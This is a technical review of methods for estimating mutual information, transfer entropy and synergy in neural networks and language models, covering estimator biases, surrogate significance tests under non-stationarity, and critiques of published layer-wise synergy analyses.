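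The difference is often much smaller than either term. If the terms are 20 and 19.5 bits, TE is 0.5 bits, but errors of 5% in opposite directions would change the estimate to about −1.5 or 2.5 bits. InfoNCE with a batch of 1,024 would cap both terms at 10 bits, so TE would come out as 0. Subtracting one lower bound from another also doesn't give a bound on the difference, as with the conditional flows in the pruning study.

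### A protocol for data with hidden low-dimensional structure

Large numbers of activations can depend on each other through only a few underlying variables. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that neural estimators can then work with surprisingly little data, because the required sample depends mainly on the number of underlying variables. Their protocol has these steps:

1. Train a critic that turns X and Y into separate short vectors and scores a pair by the dot product of its two vectors.
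2. After each pass through the data, estimate the information on the training data and on held-out data. Stop where the held-out value peaks, but report the training value from that point.
3. Repeat on halves of the data, thirds, and so on down to tenths.
4. Lengthen the critic's vectors until the estimates stop rising.
5. Plot the estimates against the number of parts. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data, and report the result with an error range. If they don't, report that the estimation failed.

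They report the training value at the step where the held-out value peaks. Overfitting raises the training value, but they argue that the held-out value is too low on average even for a well-trained critic, so they use its peak only to decide when to stop training. In their tests with known answers, the training value at that step was more accurate than the held-out value.

In one example, X and Y had 500 dimensions each but shared 4 bits of information through only ten variables. The protocol recovered this value almost exactly from 256 samples. It also worked on noisy pairs of handwritten digits that shared only the digit's class. With 16,384 pairs, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3.

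The estimate's accuracy depends strongly on the number of underlying variables. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 variables, the estimate recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 variables, it remained far too low. In the paper's mathematical model, the number of samples needed just to detect the dependence grows with the square of the number of variables.

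Estimators have other problems when the mutual information is high. For a true value of 8 bits, InfoNCE's estimate levelled off near its upper limit of 7 bits, and SMILE's was far too high when the sample was large. A version of SMILE that adds randomness to the critic's vectors was accurate. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend starting with InfoNCE and switching methods if its estimate approaches the limit or disagrees with SMILE's.

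The consistency checks are the most useful part of the protocol, because most estimators fail without any visible sign. Passing them doesn't guarantee a correct estimate, however, because if the critic is too simple to represent the dependence, the points can still lie on a straight line that leads to the wrong value.

### What the 2026 benchmark found

Foresti and colleagues tested the main families of estimators on data with known mutual information. In some tests, they transformed simple variables reversibly, each on its own, which changes their distributions but not the mutual information between them. In others, they paired real images that shared only a class or a level of brightness. No family performed best in every test.

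In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than variational ones, especially at high information, and needed much less compute. KSG worked best with k = 1. Variational estimators worked well with small samples when the information was low, but more data didn't make them accurate when the information was high. For one-dimensional variables, the average error of InfoNCE stayed at about 1.1 nats (1.6 bits) between 2,000 and 10,000 samples.

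The diffusion method worked best at high dimensions and high mutual information, though it needed more data and tended to overestimate with small samples. Its estimates also changed with the distribution of each variable, even when the dependence between the variables, and therefore the true mutual information, stayed the same. MINDE recovered 144 of 185 bits when the variables were normal but only 72 when they were uniform.

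The table gives errors in bits for pairs of images from the same class, where the true value is 3.3 bits. For the photographs, a trained network first reduced each image to 16 or 512 numbers. WKL is another nearest-neighbour method, and MINDE-C and MINDE-J are versions of MINDE.

| Estimator | Raw digits, 784 pixels | Photographs, 16 numbers | Photographs, 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Too slow | 0.00 | Too slow |
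| WKL | Too slow | 3.32 | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MINDE-C | 0.74 | 0.17 | Unstable |
| MINDE-J | Unstable | 9.38 | Unstable |

WKL's error equalled the true value at every level tested, so it probably returned zero each time. MINDE-J was off by 5.9 bits even when the two images were independent. Sophisticated methods can evidently fail on data that KSG handles almost perfectly.

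Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators, which people had expected to find the relevant structure without it. The evidence is good for this kind of task, but the images shared only their class, so a network that separates the classes well has already extracted most of the shared information. For two layers of a language model, nobody knows in advance what the compression has to preserve.

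InfoNCE was too slow on raw digits partly because the critic had to process every pair in a batch. Abdelaleem's team used the same estimator on images of that size without this difficulty, because their critic processed each image once and then scored each pair with a dot product.

Some distributions are hard for any estimator. Suppose two units are both off for 99% of inputs, and for the rest they share a value drawn uniformly from 1,000 possibilities. Their mutual information is 0.18 bits, nearly all of it from the rare inputs, which have local values of 16.6 bits each. A sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and then even the exact local values would average only about 0.01 bits. Estimates for rarely active features in a language model would have the same problem.

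### Information about one named variable

Estimation is easier when the goal is to measure the information that activations carry about a single variable with few values. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimated this information from recordings of up to 11,523 living neurons. They classified each neuron as active or silent and estimated how often it was active for each of 32 stimuli. They assumed that the neurons respond independently of one another to any given stimulus. This gives a probability for every possible population response, so they could draw 10,000 artificial responses and average the local information over them.

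For mice looking at striped patterns, 63 neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty about the pattern, and 613 came within 1% of the full 5 bits. With K stimuli, n neurons and N observations, the estimate includes about K(n + 1)/(2N) nats of false information, which grows linearly with the number of neurons rather than exponentially. The team corrected for this by repeating the estimate on parts of the data.

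The independence assumption can make the estimate too low or too high. If two neurons carry M XOR Z and Z, as in the earlier example, the method gives 0 bits instead of 1. If 1,000 neurons all repeat the same copy of a fair coin flip M, and that copy is wrong one time in ten, they carry 0.53 bits, but the method treats their errors as independent and gives almost exactly 1 bit. In recordings from a salamander's retina, the assumption failed to reproduce the strong correlations between neurons. Units in a transformer layer share inputs, so they are also unlikely to be independent given the variable.

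### Binary codes for hidden states

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the entropy of a whole layer by converting its activations into bits. A network turns each activation vector into a binary code with four times as many entries, then reconstructs the vector from the code. Training penalises reconstruction errors, the entropy of each bit, and correlations between pairs of bits. The entropy estimate is the sum of the individual bits' entropies.

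They tested this on artificial vectors made by adding a random selection of r fixed directions, each included with probability one half, so the true entropy was r bits. The estimates were accurate, but came out too high without the penalties on entropy and correlation. (The published formula includes only −p log₂ p for each bit and omits the matching term for 1 − p. That would give a fair bit an entropy of 0.5, so it may be a misprint.)

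Cho and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B's activations on 262,144 texts, training a separate code for each layer and token position. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at higher values in deeper layers. It always stayed below 700 bits for vectors of 2,048 numbers. They interpret the plateau as a limit on how much information a layer can carry.

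The comparison between layers is interesting, but the absolute values need caution. Counting distinct vectors in a sample of 262,144 texts gives an entropy of at most 18 bits. The rest of the 700 bits comes from assuming that the bits of the code are independent and could occur in combinations that nobody observed. Removing correlations between pairs of bits doesn't make that assumption true. For two fair coin flips and their XOR, every pair is independent, but the three individual entropies add up to 3 bits while the joint entropy is 2 bits. The code also loses information, since the reconstructed vectors differ noticeably from the originals. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the layer's entropy.

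### What dimension reduction removes

Researchers often avoid high-dimensional estimation by summarising a vector first. An attention head's output might be reduced to its norm (its length), and a layer's activations to their first few principal components (the directions in which they vary most). By the data processing inequality, a summary of X cannot carry more information about Y than X does, and it can carry much less.

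Suppose an attention head writes the vector v when the subject of a sentence is singular and −v when it is plural, and both are equally common. The vector carries 1 bit about whether the subject is singular or plural. Its norm carries 0 bits because it is the same in both cases, and no estimator or amount of data can recover the lost bit from the norm. The mean of the vector's entries also carries 0 bits if the entries of v add up to zero.

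Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones with the most information. If a layer has random variation with a variance of 100 in one direction and records a yes-or-no answer as ±1 in another, the first component keeps 99% of the variance but loses the answer. One alternative is to use separate data to choose directions that predict a particular variable, but the result then describes only that variable. Abdelaleem and colleagues also note that compressing X and Y separately can miss what the two have in common.

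Summarizing vectors can also make TE too high. Suppose head A stores a random bit in the sign of its vector, head C stores a copy of that bit in its norm, and at the next step A's norm becomes 1 or 2 depending on the bit. With full vectors, TE from C to A is 0, because A's past already determines the bit. With norms alone, TE is 1 bit, because A's past norm is constant and C's norm supplies the bit. Information stored in A is therefore counted as transfer from C, which can also happen when the history used is too short. This means that TE between norms is not a lower bound on TE between the vectors.

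### Decomposing continuous information

Partial information decomposition (PID) is calculated from at least three information values, so errors in each of them affect the result. The easiest approach combines the Gaussian formula with the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule for redundancy.

Suppose three attention heads with 64-dimensional outputs are completely independent, and an experimenter uses two as sources and the third as the target. With 10,000 inputs, each source appears to carry about 0.3 bits of information about the target, and the two together about 0.6. MMI then gives 0.3 bits of redundancy and 0.3 bits of synergy, although the true values are both zero. Subtracting the expected error from each information value before the decomposition brings the redundancy and synergy close to zero. This correction relies on the activations being normally distributed and the samples far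 outnumbering the dimensions.

It also can't recover a dependence that the Gaussian formula misses. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent normal variables, and let Y be a normal variable with a random magnitude and a sign that is positive when X₁ and X₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. This is a continuous XOR with 1 bit of synergy. All the correlations are zero, so every part of the Gaussian decomposition is zero.

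Normalizing flows extend the Gaussian approach. A flow is a reversible network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one, usually normal. Applying one flow to each variable leaves the information unchanged, and the experimenter can then use the Gaussian formulas. But these flows reshape each variable separately, and Foresti and colleagues point out that the dependence between the variables may still be too intricate for the simple model. In the continuous XOR, each pair of variables is independent, so reshaping them separately can't produce a correlation. Flows also keep the number of dimensions the same, so according to Abdelaleem and colleagues, they need as much data as working with the original vectors.

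The shared-exclusion rule, I_sx in the earlier table for the AND gate, defines redundancy for a single observation. It measures what one learns about the target from knowing that at least one of the two sources has its observed value:

Local redundancy = log₂ [p(y | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / p(y)]

For AND with inputs 0 and 0, the statement "at least one input is 0" makes the output certain and gives 0.415 bits. Averaging over all four input pairs gives the 0.123 bits in the table.

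One can estimate the redundancy between two continuous sources from nearest neighbours, counting a sample as near if it is close in either source. The estimate then depends on how each source is scaled. As the neighbourhoods shrink, the probability in the formula becomes an average of p(y|x₁) and p(y|x₂), weighted by the density of samples around x₁ and x₂. Multiplying one source by 10 spreads out its samples and reduces its weight, so the redundancy changes even though the source holds the same information. Transforming single units to a common distribution first makes their scales consistent, but there is no obvious equivalent for two vectors of different dimensions.

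### Choosing an estimator for a layer of 4,096 units

Suppose an experimenter has recorded the activations of a 4,096-unit layer on 100,000 texts, each on one of 32 equally likely topics, and wants to know how much information the activations carry about the topic. The answer must lie between 0 and 5 bits.

Binning is useless here because even two levels per unit allow 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ patterns. Nearly every text would have its own pattern, so the estimate would be close to 5 bits whatever the layer contained. KSG is slow and unreliable in so many dimensions. The Gaussian formula, with the topic coded as 31 numbers, would overestimate the information by about 0.9 bits. The independent-unit method of Li and colleagues would overestimate it by a similar amount before correction and might count shared errors many times.

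A classifier is the best starting point. The experimenter trains it on 80,000 texts to give each topic a probability, and tests it on the other 20,000. If q is the probability it gives to the correct topic, then:

Information about the topic ≥ 5 bits − average of −log₂ q

If the average is 1.2 bits, the layer carries at least 3.8 bits about the topic, apart from a small sampling error. A poor classifier gives a lower but still valid bound. The 3.8 bits are also well below the limit that McAllester and Stratos proved, which is about 14 bits for 20,000 samples.

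To see how much the classifier misses, the experimenter can run the 2025 protocol with InfoNCE and a batch of 1,024. This batch size puts the ceiling at 10 bits, well above the maximum of 5, and the critic's vectors can be of length 32 because it needs only one number per topic. If the estimates from subsets of the data lie on a line that extrapolates to about 3.9 bits, the classifier captures nearly all the information in the layer. A result of 4.6 would suggest that the layer contains information in a form the classifier can't use.

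Measuring how much of this layer's information the next layer keeps is much harder. If the units were independent and normally distributed, correlations of 0.8 or more between the layers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, would give at least 3,000 bits of mutual information for the whole layer. No realistic sample would be large enough to certify that many bits, and the 2025 protocol doesn't apply because the dependence involves thousands of dimensions.

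An experimenter can instead measure ten directions, provided they are chosen using separate texts. Activations along the same directions in the next layer also depend on the remaining dimensions, which act as noise and usually keep the information finite. If the activations along these directions are close to normally distributed, the Gaussian formula is adequate. With 100,000 texts, the formula would add less than 0.001 bits of false information, but the result would apply only to those ten directions.

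## Testing a measured value against surrogate data

Since estimates are rarely exactly zero even for unrelated series, a surrogate test shows how large a value chance alone would produce. For transfer entropy (TE), it has four steps:

1. State the null hypothesis. Here it is that the true TE from source to target is zero.
2. Make altered copies of the source, called surrogates, that lose any link to the target but otherwise resemble the original.
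3. Recalculate TE with each surrogate, leaving the target unchanged.
4. Count how many surrogate values are at least as large as the measured one.

If m of S surrogates reach the measured value, the p-value is (m + 1)/(S + 1). With 200 surrogates and the usual threshold of 5%, m can be at most 9 for a significant result, so a valid test gives false positives for 10/201, or 4.98%, of unrelated pairs.

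In simple cases, a formula can replace the surrogates. The formula in *JIDT* implies that for two unrelated binary series of 12,000 steps, with one past step of each, TE exceeds 0.00036 bits only 5% of the time, so even a very small value can be statistically significant.

Testing many pairs also produces many false positives. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 999,000 ordered pairs, so a valid test at the 5% level would flag about 50,000 of them even if no head influenced any other. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that would require about 20 million surrogates per pair, so researchers often limit the expected share of false positives among the flagged pairs instead.

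### What each surrogate preserves

The table shows four ways to alter a source series of twelve binary values, in which 1s become rarer over time. Spaces separate the values into blocks of four.

| Method | Series | 1s in each block |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1110 1010 0010 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Permutation of the whole series | 0110 0101 0110 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Circular shift by five steps | 0001 0111 0101 | 1, 3, 2 |
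| Permutation of the block order | 0010 1110 1010 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Permutation within each block | 1011 0110 1000 | 3, 2, 1 |

Permuting the whole series keeps only the number of 1s. A circular shift moves every value by the same number of steps and wraps the end around to the beginning, so it keeps the order except at the join. Changing the order of the blocks, an option in the software library *infomeasure-rs* (2026), keeps only the order inside blocks. Permuting values within each block scrambles their order but keeps the slow trend.

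If transfer entropy is computed from several past steps of the source, shuffling individual source values also scrambles the histories. *JIDT* avoids this by keeping each history intact and shuffling which target step it is paired with.

Each method has its own assumptions. A permutation test is exact when the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, but *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) warns that it can fail otherwise. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, Harris (2020) simulated pairs of independent binary series that usually kept their value from one step to the next. A test that treated the steps as independent wrongly found a dependence in most pairs. A test that shifted one series along the other gave 10 false positives in 1,000 independent pairs and detected the dependence in 869 of 1,000 related pairs.

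Harris proves that the shift test never exceeds its stated error rate if at least one series is stationary, meaning its statistics stay the same over time. The series must also be long enough. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that a small shift leaves a slowly changing signal almost aligned with the original, so a short recording can't supply enough independent surrogates.

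### How a shared trend looks like transfer

Suppose X and Y are independent sequences of coin flips. In the first half, each flip is 1 with probability 0.9, and in the second half, with probability 0.1. Within either half, Y gives no information about X. But if we pool the two halves, a 1 in Y suggests the flip came from the first half, where X is usually 1. The mutual information between X and Y is then 0.32 bits, and TE with one past step is 0.09 bits in each direction. Each sequence also has an active information storage of 0.32 bits, although no flip depends on the one before.

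Time acts here like the hidden driver D in the earlier example. Conditioning on which half a flip came from reduces all these values to zero.

Permuting the whole of Y spreads its 1s evenly over the run, so the surrogate TE is close to zero and the measured 0.09 bits looks significant. Shifting Y by a quarter of the run also gives a TE of zero, because each half of X then overlaps equally with both halves of Y. Only shifts close to zero or to half the run give a TE near 0.09 bits, so the measured value still looks significant under the shift test when the series is long. But if we permute Y separately within each half, the surrogate TE stays at 0.09 bits and the measured value no longer looks significant.

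Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed this with independent random binary sequences of 12,000 steps. When the probability of a 1 fell from 0.50 to 0.021 in both sequences, the ordinary permutation test flagged all 2,000 pairs. When the probability was constant, with the same overall share of 1s, the test flagged 5.8% of pairs. It also flagged all 1,800 pairs in which the probability rose in one sequence and fell in the other.

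They argue that the test is correct in a narrow sense, because the pooled series are dependent. The error is to interpret this dependence as one series influencing the other.

### Agents that never met

Their main experiments used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Such agents usually start by acting at random and gradually do so less often. Here the probability of a random action fell from 1 to 0.02 by round 7,823 of 12,000, which gave every agent's actions a trend.

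The agents played one of two games. In the public goods game, each agent chose whether to cooperate and saw only how many agents had cooperated in the previous round. In the congestion game, four agents moved along a corridor, and their rewards depended on how many arrived together.

For each of 100 random seeds, Papadopoulos and Psannis ran six separate copies of each game and chose 20 ordered pairs of learning agents from different copies. They calculated the transfer entropy (TE) for each pair using one past step and compared it with the values from 200 surrogates. The agents in a pair never interacted, so any significant TE was a false positive.

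They tried three remedies. The first was to analyse only the last 4,000 rounds of training. The second was to keep all the rounds but divide them into 32 blocks and permute the source within each block, leaving the calculation of TE unchanged. The third was to use the same surrogates but also condition TE on the block. The table gives the share of false positives among 2,000 pairs.

| Method | Public goods, one learner | Public goods, four learners | Congestion, four learners |
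|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, ordinary permutation | 100.00% | not reported | 99.95% |
| Whole run, circular shift | 100.00% | not reported | 98.2% |
| Early training excluded | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Permutation within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Conditioning on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

The larger sample in the full run doesn't explain the failure, because the first 4,000 rounds alone gave false-positive rates of 99.5% and 99.0% in the two original set-ups. The 3.05% rate is lower than intended because the agents' late actions hardly varied. Stationary random sequences with the same frequencies gave 2.65%.

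Several obvious fixes did not work. The false positive rate stayed at 100% when agents had different starting levels of randomness or different rates of decline. Conditioning on the actions of one or two agents from other runs did not lower it either. Keeping the random-action probability at 0.02 throughout reduced the rate to 23.5%, which suggests that learning itself also makes behaviour drift. Ignoring small values would have helped little, because a cutoff high enough to remove all the false positives (median 0.012 bits) would also have removed 21.7% of the genuine links in a separate public goods test where agents did interact.

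The ordinary test also fails with continuous actions, and with plain mutual information as well as TE. It flagged 39 of 40 unrelated pairs with continuous actions and a nearest-neighbour estimator, and all 400 pairs when used on mutual information between binary series.

### Detecting real links

Papadopoulos and Psannis also inserted links of known strength, because a test that never flags anything has no false positives. With probability c, the target copied the source's previous action, and otherwise it kept its own action. The table shows in how many of 200 pairs each method detected the link in the public goods game with one learner.

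| Method | c = 0 (no link) | c = 0.02 | c = 0.04 | c = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, ordinary permutation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Early training excluded | 4.5% | 26.5% | 48.5% | 82.0% |
| Permutation within blocks | 3.0% | 39.5% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Conditioning on the block | 6.5% | 21.0% | 58.0% | 98.0% |

The ordinary test reports a link whether or not there is one, so its perfect detection rate is meaningless. In the congestion game at c = 0.04, within-block permutation detected 89.0% of the links and conditioning detected 61.0%. The comparison with exclusion is less fair because the agents' actions varied less in the late rounds, so an inserted link carried less information.

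Each of the three remedies detected fewer than half of the links at c = 0.02, where transfer entropy was about 0.00036 bits in the late rounds. A negative result therefore doesn't show that there is no transfer.

Within-block permutation can also miss influence that changes slowly. In another experiment, some agents ignored what they saw and cooperated with a gradually changing probability. These agents could still influence the learners, who saw the number of cooperators. The test that excluded early training detected this influence in 57.5% of pairs, but the one that used within-block permutation detected it in only 43.2%. The permuted surrogates kept the slow trend that carried the influence, so the test counted it as part of the baseline.

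### Where the remedies fail

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend within-block permutation because it was the only remedy that kept false positives at the intended rate in both games, but this held only when the public goods game had one learner. With four learners, none of the three remedies did so. Excluding early training gave the lowest false positive rate in that case, though not significantly lower than within-block permutation. Comparing one learner with four showed that most of the difference they had first attributed to the game came from the number of learners.

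The cause has not been identified. One possibility is that four learners keep adapting to each other and change their behaviour within a single block of 375 rounds. Within-block permutation works only if the statistics stay nearly constant inside each block. Its false-positive rate reached 31.75% in artificial sequences whose probabilities changed noticeably within blocks.

In a smaller test on the one-learner game, the number of blocks mattered less once there were at least 16. The false positive rate was 78.0% with 4 blocks, 16.5% with 8, and between 2.0% and 5.5% at every setting tried from 16 to 256.

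Testing for stationarity after removing the early rounds is useful but not conclusive. The standard KPSS test accepted 95.7% of the series as stationary in the one-learner public goods game, 56.8% in the congestion game and 43.7% in the four-learner public goods game. Yet removing the early rounds left fewer false positives in the four-learner game than in the congestion game.

The evidence that drift invalidates the ordinary test is very strong, because the right answer was known and the test got nearly every pair wrong. There is less evidence for any particular remedy, since small changes in the set-up changed which one worked.

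### Series that may drift in a language model

Activations can also change systematically with position in a text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of two language models on ordinary text. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with token position, and the correlation between activations a fixed number of tokens apart depended on where in the text they were. Neither happened in stationary surrogate data. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features lasted longer in natural documents than in a shuffled control.

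If TE between two attention heads or neurons were measured over generated tokens and tested by shuffling those tokens, false positives would therefore probably be common. This is an inference, because both studies used existing text and neither calculated TE. The risk also depends on the quantity measured. For example, TE between two heads' output norms would show this effect only if both norms changed with position.

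Pooling training steps, as Pomarico and colleagues did, carries the same risk. So does pooling the layers of a model whose activations grow with depth.

Unlike with a single training run, an experimenter can record a language model on many texts. *Tests for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (Harris, 2021) describes a test that pairs the source series from one recording with the target series from another. This preserves every trend and doesn't require stationarity, but the recordings must be independent. One could pair head A's outputs on one text with head B's outputs on another, matched by token position.

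Swapping texts controls for shared trends but not for common drivers, so the test could still flag two heads that respond to the same noun one token apart.

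## Synergy across the layers of trained networks

Several teams have used partial information decomposition (PID) to compare the layers of a trained network or the stages of its training. The calculation is closest to exact in small networks whose neurons take only a few values. In language models, researchers have had to reduce each component to a single number before applying PID.

In 2017, Tycho Tax, Pedro Mediano and Murray Shanahan applied PID to pairs of neurons in generative networks, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues report in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) that these networks moved towards more unique information about the target late in training. They argue that studying pairs can mislead, and they decomposed the information in whole layers instead.

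### How many neurons it takes to read the label

Their measure, representational complexity, is the average number of neurons one has to observe together to obtain a piece of information about the label.

With three or more sources, a piece of information can be available in several ways. For example, neuron 3 might provide it alone, while neurons 1 and 2 also provide it together. Ehrlich and colleagues give each part of the decomposition a degree of synergy, m, which is the size of the smallest group of neurons that provides it. In this example m is 1. Representational complexity is the average of m, weighted by the information in each part:

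C = Σ (information in the part × its m) / I(layer; label)

C is 1 if single neurons provide all the information about the label, and it equals the number of neurons if no smaller group provides any. For two neurons, the formula simplifies to 1 + S/I, where S is their synergy and I is their total information about the label.

A layer with one neuron per class, where only the neuron for the correct class is active, has a complexity of 1. If four neurons instead encode one of 16 classes as a binary number, the complexity is 1.67. Identifying the class takes all four neurons, but each neuron alone rules out half of the classes.

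These values depend on the redundancy rule, here the shared-exclusion rule, I_sx. In another example, two neurons hold the first binary digit of a class number from 0 to 3, and two more hold the second digit. No neuron combines the digits, but I_sx counts 0.415 of the 2 bits as synergy, so the complexity is 1.21. Minimum mutual information (MMI) would count 1 bit as synergy and give 1.5. With one neuron per digit, Bertschinger and colleagues' rule would give 1. This is the copy problem again, so a complexity slightly above 1 isn't evidence that neurons have to be read together.

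Complexity also depends on the number of activation levels. Ehrlich and colleagues report a complexity of 1.89 for two eight-level neurons when the label is the XOR of whether each neuron's activation is in the upper half of its levels. The same formula gives only 1.42 for two-level neurons.

Their main experiment used 20 networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The last three hidden layers had five neurons each, because a full decomposition has 7,579 parts for five sources and more than 7.8 million for six. The team quantised each neuron's activations to eight levels. The networks classified 95.1% of new digits correctly.

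Complexity fell during training and was lower in each successive layer. In a larger network trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, the last hidden layers showed the same pattern after an initial plateau, and their complexity ended close to 1.

One possible reason is that the output layer had one neuron per class, so its complexity was 1 and the hidden layers were approaching that value. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this by training the digit networks to output the class as a binary number, which has a complexity of 1.46. The hidden layers became slightly more complex after about 10 passes through the data, but their complexity then fell below 1.46. Hidden layers therefore don't just take on the complexity of the output.

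The decline with depth is less certain than the decline during training. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried an older way of dividing information by group size, and a measure of how many dimensions the activations locally occupy. Both measures were lower after training than at their early peak, but neither fell consistently from layer to layer.

They also trained networks on digits with random labels, which a network can only memorise. Complexity peaked at around 200 passes, as accuracy on the training images rose. It then declined on the training images but stayed much higher on the test images. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that this gap could help in studying overfitting. However, the test labels were also random, so the layers could not hold real information about them, and any information measured on the test images must have been sampling error. Five eight-level neurons have 32,768 joint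 states, while a single neuron has eight, so sampling error appears mostly in large groups and raises the complexity.

Most networks have layers too wide for a full decomposition. Sampling a few neurons at random can underestimate synergy, because it misses information that requires more neurons. It can also overestimate synergy. For example, if three neurons hold M XOR Z, Z and M, the first two look purely synergistic as a pair, although the third provides M by itself.

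Merging neurons into groups is safer. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if each group contains d neurons, the true complexity lies between the value calculated for the groups and d times that value. This range is informative for groups of two but would be too wide for groups of 100. With groups of two, the value calculated for a ten-neuron layer again declined during training.

### Synergy when a network learns several tasks

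Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) asked in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* whether networks depend on their synergistic neurons. Most of their networks had one or two hidden layers of ten neurons. They took two neurons from a layer as sources and the whole next layer as the target. They then calculated synergy as a share of the pair's total information about the target and averaged it over pairs. The published graphs use MMI, and I_min gave similar results.

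Researchers trained some networks to compute the XOR of two inputs and others to copy the first input and ignore the second. They then removed neurons one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Performance fell faster when the most synergistic neurons were removed first, especially in the XOR networks. Training with dropout made the networks more redundant and more robust, but the XOR networks remained sensitive to losing synergistic neurons.

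Proca and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true. Synergistic neurons may together hold more information, the task may need that information to combine its inputs, or the information may be easier to destroy. They leave distinguishing between these explanations to future work.

Inactive neurons could also explain this result. A ReLU neuron that always outputs 0 has no synergy with any other neuron under MMI, so it ranks among the least synergistic. Removing it changes nothing, because removal means setting a neuron's output to 0. A fairer test would compare neurons that carry equal amounts of information on their own.

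Other experiments trained recurrent networks to decide which of two stimuli was stronger, in one of two input channels. Some networks learned two tasks that used the same channel, and others learned two that used different channels. When the channels differed, mixing the tasks during training gave higher accuracy and more synergy than training on one task after the other, because training in sequence made the networks partly forget the first task. Mixing made little difference to accuracy or synergy when both tasks used the same channel.

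Agents in a simulated 3D arena had to observe the objects around them and move forwards or backwards according to a logical rule. Synergy rose when the rule changed from the XOR of two objects to the parity of three, even though the agents never fully mastered the three-object rule. Synergy did not rise when only the distance to the reward increased.

Proca and colleagues conclude that networks use synergy to integrate different sources of information. The results fit this, but the copy problem could also explain them. A network that handles two channels has to hold information about both, and MMI and I_min can both count this as synergy even if the network never combines the two. Proca and colleagues suggest something close to this explanation, that synergy could partly reflect the need to encode more information in few neurons.

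They also compared layers and found that synergy was highest between the input and the first hidden layer. They call this result preliminary because the layers differed in size. For example, an input with two values has only one pair, while a layer of ten neurons has 45.

### The synergistic core of a language model

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for a similar organisation in much larger models. They followed a method that Andrea Luppi and colleagues had used on human brain scans, where synergy was high in regions associated with complex thought and redundancy was high in sensory and motor regions. The method has five steps:

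1. Give the model prompts from six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue, and let it generate 100 tokens in response to each.
2. At every token, record the norm of each attention head's output. Each head then has a series of 100 numbers per prompt.
3. For every pair of heads, apply integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to the two norms at one token and the two norms at the next. Keep two of the sixteen atoms, persistent synergy and persistent redundancy.
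4. Average each atom over the prompts, and then over all the pairs that include a given head.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first. Average the result over the heads in each layer.

Counting from the bottom, a head that ranks 900th for synergy and 200th for redundancy therefore scores 700. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, scores were highest in the middle layers and lower towards both ends. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers the synergistic core and the rest the redundant periphery.

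They found the same shape in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces most MLP blocks with many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For this model, they used the norm of each expert's output instead of each head's.

The score compares parts of a single model with each other. A high score doesn't mean a head has more synergy than redundancy in bits, because a head with modest synergy can score high if it has very little redundancy. The team also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so the height of the peak doesn't show how large the differences were.

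Repeating the analysis on copies of Pythia-1B, an open model, saved at different stages of training showed that the peak was absent at the start and emerged gradually. This is good evidence that the transformer architecture alone doesn't create the peak, but it doesn't establish what the score measures, because training also changes how the heads' outputs vary from token to token.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say that the result fits earlier work showing a shift from redundancy to synergy during training, and cite the 2017 study of generative networks. Ehrlich and colleagues say the same study found a shift towards unique information. The direction of change during training is evidently still unsettled, so the Pythia series does not merely confirm an established result.

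### Whether persistence alone could produce the peak

Persistent synergy is a form of storage in the ΦID scheme, so it excludes the step in which a component combines its inputs. Even an accurate measurement would therefore locate lasting joint information rather than integration.

The measurement may also be inaccurate. As derived earlier, MMI gives two unrelated components a persistent synergy equal to twice the active information storage (AIS) of the component that stores less.

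If the norms of two independent heads are normally distributed, and each has a correlation of 0.5 between one token and the next, their persistent synergy is 0.415 bits. If both correlations are 0.2, it is 0.059 bits. If all the heads in a model were independent, ranking them by average synergy would rank them by how persistent their norms are. The synergistic core would then be the layers where norms change most slowly, even though no heads work together.

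Real heads aren't independent, since they all read the same text, but the paper's graph results are also what one would expect if persistence were responsible. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated the heads as a network, with links weighted by synergy or by redundancy. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning that short, strong paths connected the heads. The redundancy network had higher modularity, meaning that it split into clusters. The researchers interpret this as a sign of integration and a similarity to the human brain. But independent memories would link all pairs of persistent heads, without clusters, because the weight of each link depends only on how persistent the two heads are.

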